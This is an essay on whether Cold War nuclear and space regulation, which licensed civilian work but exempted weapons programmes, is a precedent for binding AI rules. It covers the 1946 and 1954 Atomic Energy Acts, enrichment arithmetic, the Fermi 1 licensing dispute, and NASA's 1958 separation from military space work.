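# Civilian rules and exempt weapons work in the Cold War, and whether AI allows the same separation

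## The argument about civilian rules and exempt weapons work

During the Cold War the United States ran its nuclear industry under two sets of rules. A company needed a federal licence to operate a power station, and officials could refuse to grant one. The government made its bombs in its own plants, which mostly needed no such licence. Similarly, private firms later needed a licence to launch a rocket, but the armed forces did not. Nuclear technology and rockets are both dual-use, meaning they have civilian and military uses.

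This history is now part of a dispute about artificial intelligence (AI). Many American politicians and companies hold that the United States cannot put binding safety rules on its AI developers while it competes with China. One reply is that the country put binding rules on reactors and rockets while it competed with the Soviet Union. But officials may have accepted those rules partly because weapons work was exempt, and it may be impossible to split AI into a regulated civilian part and an exempt military part.

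The rules in dispute mainly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as recent versions of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT. Developers train them at great expense on enormous quantities of text and computer code. The models are called general-purpose because each one can draft a contract, write software, summarise intelligence reports or look for weak points in a computer network without being rebuilt for each task. Many researchers also include danger in the definition of a frontier model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) gives the usual wording: highly capable models whose abilities could pose a severe risk to public safety.

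### The race argument

The race argument is the claim that binding domestic safety rules would let a rival power get ahead. Phillips (2026), in *Will regulating AI let China get ahead*, calls it the main argument against regulation. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China is to "outrace them in innovation", not to load developers with European-style rules (quoted in Abiri, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025). Laffin (2026), in *America couldn't govern AI if it wanted to*, argues that regulation needs a shared morality that Americans no longer have, so the realistic path is to beat China and pray that the catastrophes are small.

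Companies have used the argument to oppose particular bills. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this back to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The site warned that the bill would let China take the lead. A year later a group with funding from Meta ran advertisements on the same theme, and its chief executive attacked state AI laws in much the same words.

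None of this makes the argument false. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, says it depends on three conditions: the speed developers gain by going without rules must produce a lasting lead, rules must slow developers down noticeably, and the security that comes with the lead must be worth more than the safety the country gives up for it. Abiri denies that any of the three holds. Against the first, Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine per cent to two in thirteen months.

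Newer figures don't settle that first point. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), Dan Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months, with roughly seven times China's computing capacity. A lead that short is hardly durable, which supports Abiri's argument, but it also supports the other side, because a rule that delayed American developers by half a year could use up most of it. It is doubtful that any rule now proposed would delay them that much. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, estimates the cost of such rules at one or two per cent of the cost of training.

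The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *AI Regulation and the China Question* (2026) that much regulation protects Americans from harm done in America and is worth having whatever China does. He observes that it would be hard to defend suspending libel or fraud law for AI companies until China imposed similar constraints. He would apply the same reasoning to a new AI commission, as long as it did not stifle useful work such as AI that defends against cyberattacks.

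US practice also contradicts the strongest form of the race argument, the claim that rivalry rules out binding rules altogether. The Trump administration has mostly let developers move as fast as they can, but by October 2026 it was running what *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes as a de facto licensing system for AI models, under an unpublished framework.

### The historical reply

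In 2023 a Microsoft executive told a reporter that Americans should view competition with China much as they had viewed competition with Russia during the Cold War. Robert Wright quotes the remark in Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots* and replies that China was already writing stricter AI rules than the United States, and that a country that lets a new technology throw it into chaos has lost to its rival anyway. Another answer is that Washington regulated a great deal during the Cold War.

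Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, make a version of this argument in The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025). The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies into the nuclear business and put them under a single federal regulator, the Atomic Energy Commission. The United States then led in both commercial and military nuclear technology for generations while facing a hostile great power. They conclude that AI needs a clear, central regulator too.

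People with quite different politics use the same history. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, opposes current efforts to loosen reactor safety rules so that nuclear plants can power data centres. Its *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* quotes a passage stressing that the thresholds now under attack date from the nuclear arms race. If officials could accept such limits then, a race is a poor reason to drop them now. Commercial rocketry is a second case, because federal licensing of private launches also began before the Cold War ended.

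The reply shows that rivalry and strict civilian licensing can coexist, but it is much weaker as an explanation of why they did. De La Bruyère and Picarsic credit the 1954 framework with American leadership in both military and commercial uses. However, the licences covered companies, whose power stations did not deter the Soviet Union.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Hatz reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. The works broadly agree on why the comparison is appealing: both technologies are dual-use, matter to the balance of power, and could do catastrophic harm. They also list many differences: AI is software, it changes quickly, private industry leads its development, outsiders have trouble monitoring it, and there is no shared alarm of the kind that followed Hiroshima. Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful despite these differences, because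 it is worth learning that a policy that worked for uranium would fail for AI.

Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz criticize the nuclear comparison more harshly in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. They argue that AI has uses across the whole economy, whereas nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI also has no ingredient as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium; advanced chips come closest, but they are smuggled. AI's military value increases gradually, while even one old-fashioned nuclear bomb changes a country's standing. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, adds that export controls have historically worked far less well on software and data than on physical goods.

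Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds the nuclear comparison helpful on one point, the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person, whether a president with launch authority or the head of an AI company. But Gibbons quotes two experts who see no nuclear equivalent to the public release of a powerful general tool. The comparison also depends heavily on whether people are thinking of nuclear weapons or nuclear energy. An editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, *‘Nuclear energy’ or ‘nuclear weapons’?* (2026), discusses an American commentator's remark that Washington treats advanced AI like nuclear weapons while Beijing treats it like nuclear energy.

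Most of these objections concern the spread of a technology across borders. They are arguments against an international inspectorate for AI, or a treaty on the nuclear model, but they barely weaken the historical reply, which depends only on the fact that a state in a race bound its own companies. The papers on domestic safety rules in Hatz's review are rather optimistic. In one of them, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues propose borrowing a principle from reactor regulation, that developers must show that their activities keep certain risks below a fixed threshold. The objection about generality is the exception, because if one model does both civilian and military work, a rule for companies may also apply to the armed forces.

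### The rejoinder

The nearest published statement of this argument is in *AI and the A-bomb*, where Kevin Klyman and Raphael Piliero (2024) write that the sharp line between civil and military nuclear programmes "has no analogue for AI". A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel. No comparable "mode" separates peaceful AI from harmful AI, because the system that helps a chemist find a drug could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. However, Klyman and Piliero are writing about how to stop dangerous technology from spreading between countries, and they do not apply the point to domestic regulation.

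Two other statements come close to this argument. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) includes a table that rates nuclear technology as separable, by enrichment level, and AI as inseparable, but it is arguing about international limits on military AI. Matt Reardon, who commented on Sunstein's essay, does write about domestic rules. He grants that Sunstein's examples are sensible, but says the current debate is about rules strong enough to guard against existential risk, and that those rules apply directly to the dual-use work central to AI development. He does not mention the Cold War.

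No one seems to have joined these pieces into a single argument against the historical reply. The following version is therefore a reconstruction:

1. Weapons work was exempt. It was the race-critical work of the Cold War, the work on which Washington believed its position against Moscow depended, and the civilian regulators had no power to license or stop it.
2. The exemption helped make strict civilian rules acceptable.
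3. Nobody can divide frontier AI in the same way, because companies and armed forces use the same general models.
4. So the nuclear and space precedents give less support to binding AI rules than they seem to.

The argument depends heavily on what "divide" means in the third premise. Separation can be legal, when the law treats two activities differently. The government built nine reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, to supply its weapons complex, while a commercial power reactor needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains. Separation can be organisational, when different bodies do the work, as NASA and the Air Force did in space. It can be physical, as when a classified computer network has its own machines and no connection to the public internet. It can also be technical, when the things used are different, as the low-enriched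 uranium in a power station differs from the highly enriched uranium in a bomb.

A legislature can create legal separation for any technology with a single clause. China seems to have done so for AI. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply only to products for the public, according to a Reuters report that Abiri cites, and an undated opinion piece on Fox News says China has a robust system for regulating public and commercial AI but does not regulate military use. Since a legislature can always write an exemption, the third premise has to be about technical separation, meaning that a rule on how a company trains its frontier model also governs the model that the armed forces later receive, whatever the statute says about military use.

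### What would count against each premise

The first premise can be checked against the historical record. It would be weakened by a statute that let the civilian regulator license bomb plants, a case in which the regulator closed one, or evidence that officials thought the race depended on civilian work. Hatz discusses a study of the Space Race that stresses national prestige as a motive, and prestige came from civilian missions as well as missiles. In support of the premise, *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (2025) describes the line between civilian and military technology as pronounced during the East-West conflict and as eroding after it. However, this broad judgement about technology does not establish which work officials thought the race depended on.

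The second premise is much harder to test, because it concerns people's reasons. Hearings or memoranda would support it if they showed that officials accepted civilian rules on the understanding that weapons plants stayed exempt. Records would count against it if they showed that lawmakers acted from fear of accidents or to reassure investors, without considering the arsenal. It would also count against the premise if Congress or the courts had narrowed the exemption during the rivalry and civilian rules had stayed as strict. Even good records would leave some doubt, because we can't observe a Cold War without the exemption.

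Another possible explanation is that officials tolerated strict rules for power stations because a slower electricity industry did not mean fewer warheads. Scott Alexander remarks similarly in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that no part of American car policy rests on a fear that research on consumer cars will affect tanks. If so, the legal exemption mattered little, and officials could accept the rules because the two technologies were so separate. The second premise would then be wrong as stated, but this would hardly help anyone who relies on the precedent, because AI is supposed to lack that separation.

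The best evidence against the third premise would be armed forces that kept their advantage with their own models, or civilian rules that did not apply to the shared part of development. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) gives some reason to doubt the premise. Drones use different machine-learning models from those of the frontier companies, and the cost and uncertainty of putting a general model into military service limit how much civilian progress carries over. But a Pentagon memorandum of January 2026 orders system designs that allow components to be replaced "at commercial velocity" (quoted in Singh, 2026, *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*). A military that wants to keep pace with the commercial market has an interest in how fast that market moves.

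The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich questions the nuclear half of the comparison. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, she writes that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons arose because states disagreed about where the line between peaceful and dangerous uses lay. They settled it through long political, legal and technical bargaining. Enrichment supports her point, since the same kind of centrifuge can make reactor fuel or bomb material. If negotiators had to create the nuclear line, the lack of one in AI may only mean that nobody has done the work yet, although a line through a single AI model looks harder to draw than one at a level of enrichment. Arms-control scholars would describe the difficulty in terms of distinguishability (how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones) and integration (how deeply both the economy and the armed forces depend on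 the technology).

The fourth premise is the conclusion, and it only weakens the Cold War as a precedent, which might be less than opponents of regulation want. Binding rules could still be wise if they placed little burden on developers or prevented the sort of domestic harm that Sunstein describes, and neither reason depends on the Cold War. The conclusion would fail outright if, at some point before 1991, strict rules had applied to work critical to the race and the United States had still kept its position.

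## Nuclear energy from one secret programme to licensed and exempt plants, 1945 to 1974

Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) doubted that anyone could fully separate the peaceful uses of atomic energy from the military ones. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* called the two lines of development "interchangeable and interdependent" for much of their course. In 1954 Congress let private companies build reactors under licence but left the government's bomb plants outside the licensing system. Because there was no clean technical dividing line, Congress based the distinction on who owned a plant and what it was for.

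### "Dangerous" and "safe" activities

In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada promised to seek international control of atomic energy, and the State Department needed a plan to take to the United Nations. Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, chaired the committee responsible for the plan. In January 1946 the committee appointed five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that sells electricity. The other four were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and three executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. Most people call their report *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

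Within two months, the consultants had unanimously rejected their first idea, which was to have countries promise not to build bombs and to rely on inspectors alone to check. A country with a peaceful nuclear industry would already have much of what it needed for a bomb, so the promise would rest on good faith. Inspectors would have to watch every stage between the mine and the weapon, and by one estimate a single enrichment plant would need 300 of them. They would have to know as much as the operators about a constantly changing science, and the consultants doubted that able people would take a job that consisted largely of looking for cheats. A government that suspected its rival of cheating would also have a strong reason to cheat.

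Barnard and his fellow consultants proposed instead to give the dangerous work to an international authority, which would own and run the plants. Countries and companies could do the rest under licence. To make a bomb, a country has to obtain uranium, produce enough plutonium or uranium-235 from it, and build a weapon. The consultants called an activity dangerous if it accomplished any of these steps, or could after small alterations.

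By that test, the dangerous activities were uranium mining, enrichment, running reactors that made plutonium, extracting the plutonium, and research on atomic explosives. Radioactive tracers for medicine and research were safe, as were small research reactors. The consultants also counted some power reactors as safe, though more marginally. These reactors would need supervision and "denatured" fuel, meaning fuel mixed with something that made it hard to use in an explosive. The consultants thought a country would need two or three years to turn the fuel of one such reactor into a small number of bombs.

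*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* divided nuclear work into dangerous and safe activities, rather than military and civilian ones. It classed a mine that supplied only power stations as dangerous, along with a reactor that sold electricity while it made plutonium. The safe reactors needed fuel made in the dangerous ones. According to the report, every kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous one, so roughly half of all nuclear electricity would belong to the international monopoly.

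Control looked practicable because uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, so the authority would have a single material to follow from the mine onward. But the consultants expected that their line would have to move. Further research might make denatured fuel usable in weapons, for instance, and they wanted the authority to do its own research so it could redraw the line in time. In a follow-up to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, experts wrote that the public had already misunderstood how much safety denaturing could offer.

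### One owner for everything

The United Nations never set up the authority, but the U.S. Congress separately created a similar arrangement at home, with the federal government as the single owner. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) established the Atomic Energy Commission, with five members appointed by the President, and gave it nearly everything the Army had built during the war. The Commission owned all the fissionable material in the country, including any made later. It also owned every plant that could produce such material, except research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. The Commission made the bombs too, but the President had to renew his consent at least once a year.

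Licences existed on paper, but section 7 ruled them out for almost any activity that also produced fissionable material. An ordinary uranium reactor makes plutonium whenever it runs, so this clause closed nuclear power to private companies. Even for a use that the clause allowed, the Commission first had to report on its likely social, political, economic and international effects, and Congress then had ninety days to consider it.

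The secrecy rules were just as broad. "Restricted data" covered the design of weapons, the production of fissionable material, and the use of that material to generate power, so giving away a power reactor's secrets broke the same section as giving away a bomb's. The penalties went up to death or life imprisonment, but a court could impose those only if the jury recommended it and the offender had meant to injure the United States. Congress also forbade any exchange of information with other countries on industrial uses until it had declared, by joint resolution, that effective international safeguards existed.

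Congress already expected private companies to enter the nuclear field eventually, according to Ponangi and Lutz's brief for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, *U.S. Federal Oversight of Nuclear Reactors by NRC, DOE, and DoD* (2025). Until they did, the United States had no civilian nuclear industry for rules to slow down. The early years of the arms race, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, are therefore not an example of strict civilian regulation during a race.

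### How far the physical line runs

Natural uranium consists almost entirely of uranium-238. Only 0.711 per cent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in most reactors. A typical power reactor needs fuel with about 4 per cent uranium-235, while bomb designers want about 90 per cent. An enrichment plant separates natural uranium into a product richer in uranium-235 and a waste, called tails, that contains less of it.

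Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). The number of units depends on the quantities and concentrations and not on the machinery, so it is the same for a gaseous diffusion plant of the 1940s and a modern centrifuge plant. The calculation begins by giving each kilogram of uranium a value that depends on x, the fraction of it that is uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

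This value is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture gets closer to being purely one or the other. The separative work is the value of what leaves the plant minus the value of what went in:

SWU = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f)

P, T and F are the kilograms of product, tails and feed, and p, t and f are the fraction of uranium-235 in each. The plant neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, so F = P × (p − t) / (f − t), and T = F − P.

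Suppose a plant makes 1 kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 per cent uranium-235 and leaves 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in its tails. It needs (0.90 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003), or about 218 kilograms of natural uranium, of which 217 end up as tails. The value per kilogram is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. Multiplying each value by its quantity, then subtracting the feed from the sum of the product and tails, gives 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6, or about 193 units of separative work.

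About two-thirds of the work of enriching uranium for a bomb is done by the time it reaches 4 per cent, the level of ordinary reactor fuel. The kilogram of bomb material requires 24.2 kilograms of uranium at 4 per cent, and each of those takes 5.28 units to make, for a total of about 128 units. At 20 per cent the figure is about 174 units, or nine-tenths of the work. Most of the work goes into the early stages because the plant is still handling so much material. By the time the uranium reaches 4 per cent, the plant has discarded 194 of the original 218 kilograms.

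A plant with a capacity of 100,000 units a year could therefore make about 19 tonnes of reactor fuel, or about 520 kilograms of bomb material if its operators rearranged the equipment. The uranium in a power station can't produce a nuclear explosion, and the company that owns the station has no means of enriching it further. It would thus be fairly easy to write a rule for power stations that didn't affect bomb plants, but a rule for enrichment plants would affect both fuel and bomb production unless lawmakers wrote in an exception.

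Any reactor with uranium-238 in its fuel produces plutonium, so a civilian power station can also make material for weapons. When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, it becomes uranium-239, which decays within days into neptunium-239 and then into plutonium-239. Because plutonium is a separate element, a chemical plant can extract it from the used fuel without any enrichment. Operators who want it for weapons remove the fuel early, before too much of the heavier isotope plutonium-240 builds up, whereas power companies prefer to leave the fuel in longer to get more energy from it. The same kind of reactor can be run either way, which is why the consultants of 1946 had wanted no uranium-238 in their safe power reactors beyond what denaturing required.

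### Licences and exemptions in the 1954 Act

By 1954 Congress wanted private companies to take part in nuclear energy. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* made it a crime for any "person" in the United States to make, acquire or possess a reactor without a licence from the Commission, or a plant that produced plutonium or enriched uranium, which the Act calls special nuclear material. An offender could go to prison for five years, or for much longer if he had meant to harm the country.

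Section 103 covered commercial licences of up to forty years. Applicants had to meet the Commission's safety standards, and the Commission had to refuse any licence that would endanger national defence or public health and safety. It could issue commercial licences only after finding in writing that the type of plant was of practical value to industry. Until then, a company that wanted to build a power reactor had to apply under section 104, which covered medical treatment, research and demonstration plants. For demonstration plants, Congress told the Commission to impose "the minimum amount" of regulation that would let it meet its duties to defence and public safety.

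The licensing rules apply to any "person", a term that includes companies, states, foreign governments and every federal agency "other than the Commission". The Commission therefore needed no licence for its own plants, but a federal agency that wanted to sell nuclear electricity did. Ponangi and Lutz describe the definition as leaving out the Commission's contractors too. In the 1954 text, however, contractors are exempt under section 110, which requires no licence to build or run facilities "under contract with and for the account of the Commission". Contractors could therefore do the work in the government's weapons plants without a licence.

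The Department of Defense counted as a "person" under the Act, so it needed its own exemption. Section 91 let the President authorise it to make or acquire atomic weapons and military reactors, and section 110 exempted those reactors from licensing. The President could not use this power to let the armed forces produce their own special nuclear material, except what a military reactor made incidentally, so the Commission kept control of producing bomb material.

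Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations repeats these exemptions in section 50.11, *Exceptions and exemptions from licensing requirements*. Its present wording comes from a 1975 rule, amended in 2000. The section exempts from licensing the Defense Department's authorised reactors, and most work that prime contractors do for the Energy Department at government sites or on atomic weapons. Some other contractors are exempt only if the regulator first decides that their work can go ahead without undue risk to the public. *A Sustainable Nuclear Future Requires Transparent Regulation* (Hanson, 2025) adds that the exemptions have limits, which President Trump's 2025 executive orders have made important again. A Defense Department reactor must serve mainly military purposes, and the Energy Department may not use its authority to run a commercial power programme.

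Congress gave no reason in the Act for exempting weapons work, so it is unclear whether the exemption helped make civilian rules acceptable. Lawmakers may have insisted on it to protect the arsenal, and they did declare the common defence the "paramount objective" of the whole policy. Or they may have seen no need for licences, because the Commission already owned the bomb plants and would have gained little from applying to itself. It could order its contractors to work safely without a licence, and section 41 of the Act required them to obey its safety rules and admit its inspectors.

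Before 1974, the bomb plants were exempt from licensing, but the civilian regulator still controlled them as their owner. The Atomic Energy Commission's five members licensed power stations and also ran the weapons complex. They were not free to slow the plants down, because the President decided every year how much special nuclear material the Commission had to produce.

### Plutonium from licensed reactors

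The Act also tied the licensed reactors to the government's stock of bomb material. Under section 52, the United States owned any plutonium from the moment a private reactor produced it. The company received a "fair price" for producing it, and Congress told the Commission to consider the plutonium's value for its intended use by the government when setting that price. The Commission could guarantee its prices for up to seven years. A utility planning a reactor could therefore count on some income from plutonium, and the only buyer was the agency that made the country's nuclear weapons. The Act's chapter on special nuclear material did not prohibit the use of civilian plutonium in bombs.

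Other clauses gave the Commission rights over the reactors themselves. If Congress declared war or a national emergency, the Commission could take back the nuclear material, suspend licences, or order a licensed reactor to operate. It could also take over and run a reactor whose licence it had revoked, if its production programme needed the reactor and it paid compensation. The Commission could in turn supply civilian electricity by selling energy from its own production plants, as it later did with the N Reactor at Hanford.

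Under these provisions, the legal separation of the 1950s did not keep civilian and military materials apart, and a strict rule for power stations could have reduced the government's supply of plutonium. That would have been a serious objection to civilian rules only if the arsenal had depended on plutonium from power stations, and Congress did not plan for it to do so. Congress directed the Commission to produce special nuclear material in its own facilities, and the President's yearly production figure applied to that output. Delays at a power company would not have affected production there.

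### A utility and the Army apply for a reactor

The difference between the licensed and exempt systems is easiest to see in the steps each applicant had to take. Under the 1954 Act a utility that wanted a commercial licence went through roughly the following:

1. The utility applied in writing and under oath. It described its technical and financial qualifications, the site, the design of the reactor and the nuclear material it would need.
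2. The Commission informed the local electricity regulator and nearby utilities, published a notice once a week for four weeks, and then waited another four. It also asked the Attorney General whether the licence would harm competition.
3. Anyone whose interests the project might affect could demand a hearing and take part in it. Whoever lost could ask a court to review the final decision.
4. If the application was acceptable, the Commission issued a construction permit with a date by which the utility had to finish.
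5. Once the reactor was complete, the Commission checked that it matched the application and would comply with the Act and the safety rules. Only then did the utility get its operating licence, and the people at the controls needed licences of their own.

The Commission could later revoke the licence for false statements, for breaking the rules, or because of new facts that would have led it to refuse the application.

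The Army's process was much shorter. In 1954 the Army Corps of Engineers and the Commission set up a joint programme to supply power to remote bases. According to Ponangi and Lutz, the programme built and ran eight reactors between 1957 and 1976. For each reactor, the operator sent the Commission a Hazard Summary Report, which described what could go wrong and the consequences. The Commission reviewed the report internally and gave administrative approval without a public process. Ponangi and Lutz conclude that these reactors were not formally regulated.

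That may understate the quality of the safety work. The Army's first reactor, the SM-1, stood at Fort Belvoir, close to Washington, and its designers took the location seriously. The contractor, Alco Products, estimated in its 1955 *Hazards Summary Report for the Army Package Power Reactor* that a melted core would release up to 100 million curies of radioactivity. It thought that only sabotage or bombing could break the container around the reactor, but it also considered what would happen to the surrounding area if the container broke. The later *Hazards Summary Report for the Army Package Power Reactor SM-1, Task XVII* describes this container as a steel shell 60 feet high, lined with two feet of concrete, and calculates that it could hold all the energy from the worst possible accident.

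Some Army reactors went before the same outside experts as civilian ones, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advised the Commission on reactor safety. In November 1960 its chairman reported to the Commission on the SM-1A, a reactor for Fort Greely in Alaska (Silverman, 1960, *Report on Fort Greely (SM-1A) Reactor Facility*). The committee had studied two hazard reports and talked to the Army and its contractors. It asked for regular leak tests, a check of the instruments and careful monitoring of the heating system, in case radioactivity built up in the buildings. With those provisions it thought the reactor could run "without undue risk to the health and safety of the public".

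The SM-1A was an easy case because few people lived nearby and it closely followed a design already working at Fort Belvoir. But the letter suggests that the two systems differed less in their engineering standards than in outsiders' power to challenge decisions. A resident of Monroe County, Michigan, could demand a hearing on the reactor that a group of utilities planned to build there, whereas nobody living near an Army reactor had that right. Alco Products, the contractor for one Army reactor, even marked the cover of its *Hazards Summary Report Prepackaged Nuclear Power Plant for an Ice Cap Location* "official use only". Hanson similarly criticises the defence and energy departments today for setting standards for acceptable risk that have never faced the public debate that the civilian regulator's have.

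The Army programme also complicates the claim that the exemption existed to protect work critical to the race. World Nuclear News reports in *US Army finalises plans to decommission historic reactor* that the SM-1A supplied heat and electricity to a base in Alaska from 1962 to 1972. It is hard to believe that the balance with Moscow depended on it. The exemption was available to any military reactor the President authorised, including the Navy's propulsion reactors, which did matter to the rivalry. Not every military-owned reactor was exempt, however. Ponangi and Lutz mention a research reactor at the Armed Forces Radiobiology Research Institute that operates under an ordinary civilian licence.

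### How strict were the civilian rules?

How demanding the licensing steps were in practice depended largely on how the Commission used its discretion. The best-known test came in 1956, when the Power Reactor Development Company, a consortium of utilities, applied to build a fast breeder reactor, later known as Fermi 1, in Monroe County. A breeder is designed to produce more fissionable material than it consumes, and there was little experience with the type.

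The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards then warned that there was "insufficient information available at this time" to be sure that the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. The Commission withheld the committee's report from the governor of Michigan and from the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional committee that supervised it. The Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, attended the groundbreaking ceremony while the application was still under review. The Commission later granted a "conditional" construction permit. This account comes from Ponangi and Lutz, who rely on the regulator's official history, Walker and Wellock's *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (2010).

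The two-stage procedure made this easier because the final check came only after construction. The Commission could let the company start building and leave the open safety questions for later. But by then the company would have spent a great deal of money, and refusing the operating licence would be much harder than refusing the construction permit. The Commission had not broken off the review or waived the licence, but it was hardly strict, since it hid its own experts' warning and issued the permit anyway.

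The Commission had good reasons to want the reactor built. Its job included promoting nuclear power, and Congress had told it to encourage wide participation in peaceful uses of atomic energy. It shared the cost of early power reactors with utilities through the Cooperative Power Reactor Demonstration Program. In 1957 Congress also passed the Price-Anderson Act, which set up a system of insurance and liability to lower the risk for private investors. The Commission therefore had to judge the safety of projects it was helping to fund, and refusing many of them would have made its own programme look like a failure.

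The Fermi 1 dispute led to stricter rules. The staff of the Joint Committee considered three reforms: compulsory public hearings before decisions on construction permits, publication of reactor safety reports, and separation of the Commission's regulatory and promotional work. Congress adopted the first two in 1957. The staff advised against splitting the Commission yet because commercial nuclear power was too young, and the Commission came to the same conclusion in 1961.

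The United States had binding civilian rules from 1954 and tightened them in 1957, in the middle of the arms race. This supports the view that a country can regulate its companies while it competes with a rival, but it is weaker evidence that the rules could be strict. De La Bruyère and Picarsic recommend the 1954 framework as a model for AI, but the regulator under that framework shared its applicants' ambitions.

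The dispute also bears on why officials accepted the rules they had. In Ponangi and Lutz's account, the arguments over Fermi 1 concerned public danger, secrecy and the Commission's conflict of interest, and the split was delayed because the industry was immature. Nobody seems to have argued that tougher licensing of power stations would help the Soviet Union, or that it was tolerable because the weapons plants were exempt. Their account is a short brief on licensing, so people may have made such arguments elsewhere. But the absence of these arguments from the brief is what one would expect if the pace of civilian reactor construction had little to do with the number of warheads.

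As the industry grew, the Commission had far more work, and by the late 1960s critics of its double role were harder to ignore. In the early 1970s President Nixon proposed breaking it up. In 1973 its own director of regulation, L. Manning Muntzing, told Congress that almost everyone who had studied the problem agreed that a separate regulator was needed, and that the time had come. Congress passed the Energy Reorganization Act in 1974, so that the agency licensing power stations would no longer own the bomb plants. Hanson recalls that when the Act took effect in January 1975, President Ford said the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission should end the worry about one agency both developing and regulating civilian nuclear power.

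## Civilian and military space programmes that shared rockets, 1958 to 1988

Civilian and military space work were never as separate as nuclear power stations and bomb plants. Congress put them under different organisations in 1958, but for the next thirty years both depended on the same few types of rocket. In 1986 a fault in one of these, the Space Shuttle, left both scientific probes and military satellites stuck in storage.

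### The 1958 division

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. The following July, Congress passed the *National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958*, which created the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA). Section 102 made a civilian agency responsible for American space activities, except those "peculiar to or primarily associated with" weapons, military operations or the defence of the country. The Department of Defense kept those activities and the research they required, so it could keep building missiles and military satellites without NASA's permission.

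The word "primarily" left plenty of room for argument, since a rocket that could put a scientific instrument into orbit could also put up a spy camera. Congress gave the doubtful cases to the President, who decided which agency would direct each major activity and could let both work on the same thing at once. A liaison committee, with equal numbers from NASA and the defence side, kept each informed of the other's plans. If NASA's Administrator and the Secretary of Defense still couldn't agree, even over whether a project counted as a space activity, either could take the matter to the President, whose decision was final.

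This separation was organisational and involved no regulation. NASA bought and flew spacecraft, but it had no power to license anyone's rocket or to stop the Air Force from launching one. Space had no licensing comparable to that of power stations until 1984. The U.S. Code (2023) still sets out the division in nearly the same words.

Congress wanted to separate the civilian and military space programmes, but not their hardware. The National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958 told NASA and the armed forces to share useful discoveries and avoid duplicating each other's equipment. It also allowed any federal agency to give NASA "aeronautical and space vehicles" free of charge, and its definition of these included missiles. In *Invitation to Struggle*, the historian Dwayne Day describes rivalry among policymakers but remarkable cooperation among the people who ran the launches.

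### Missiles that carried astronauts

NASA's first astronauts flew on converted missiles. The Army's Redstone took two Mercury astronauts on short flights in 1961, and the Air Force's Atlas put four more into orbit over the next two years. The Titan II, which the Air Force had ordered as an intercontinental nuclear missile, launched the two-man Gemini crews in 1965 and 1966.

The most important changes gave the crew a chance of surviving a failure. Engineers added sensors to detect signs of trouble, such as falling engine pressure or a rocket turning too fast. On Mercury flights, the sensors could trigger the escape system automatically, while on Gemini they warned the astronauts, who decided whether to escape.

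Converting a missile to carry satellites was also fairly simple. In *Assured Access*, a history of Air Force launches, Spires (2022) traces the service's space rockets to refurbished missiles and finds that their basic engineering changed little until about 2000. In January 1986 the Air Force ordered the conversion of 13 retired Titan II missiles. According to *Assured Access*, the contractor added a nose cone to protect the satellite and fittings to hold it, enlarged a tank, strengthened some parts, and installed new guidance, telemetry and self-destruct equipment. The first converted missile carried a classified intelligence satellite in September 1988, and a later one carried Landsat, which photographs the Earth.

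Uranium for a power station differs measurably from uranium for a bomb, but an inspector looking at a Titan II on its launch pad could not have told whether it was serving a civilian or a military programme. The payload and the customer determined whether a launch was military.

### One safety rule for both programmes

Both programmes launched from Air Force ranges on the coasts of Florida and California, where the Air Force's safety rules applied to both. Before a launch, safety staff worked out a corridor in which the rocket could fly without endangering people below. The rocket carried explosives so that an officer on the ground could blow it up if it strayed or went out of control.

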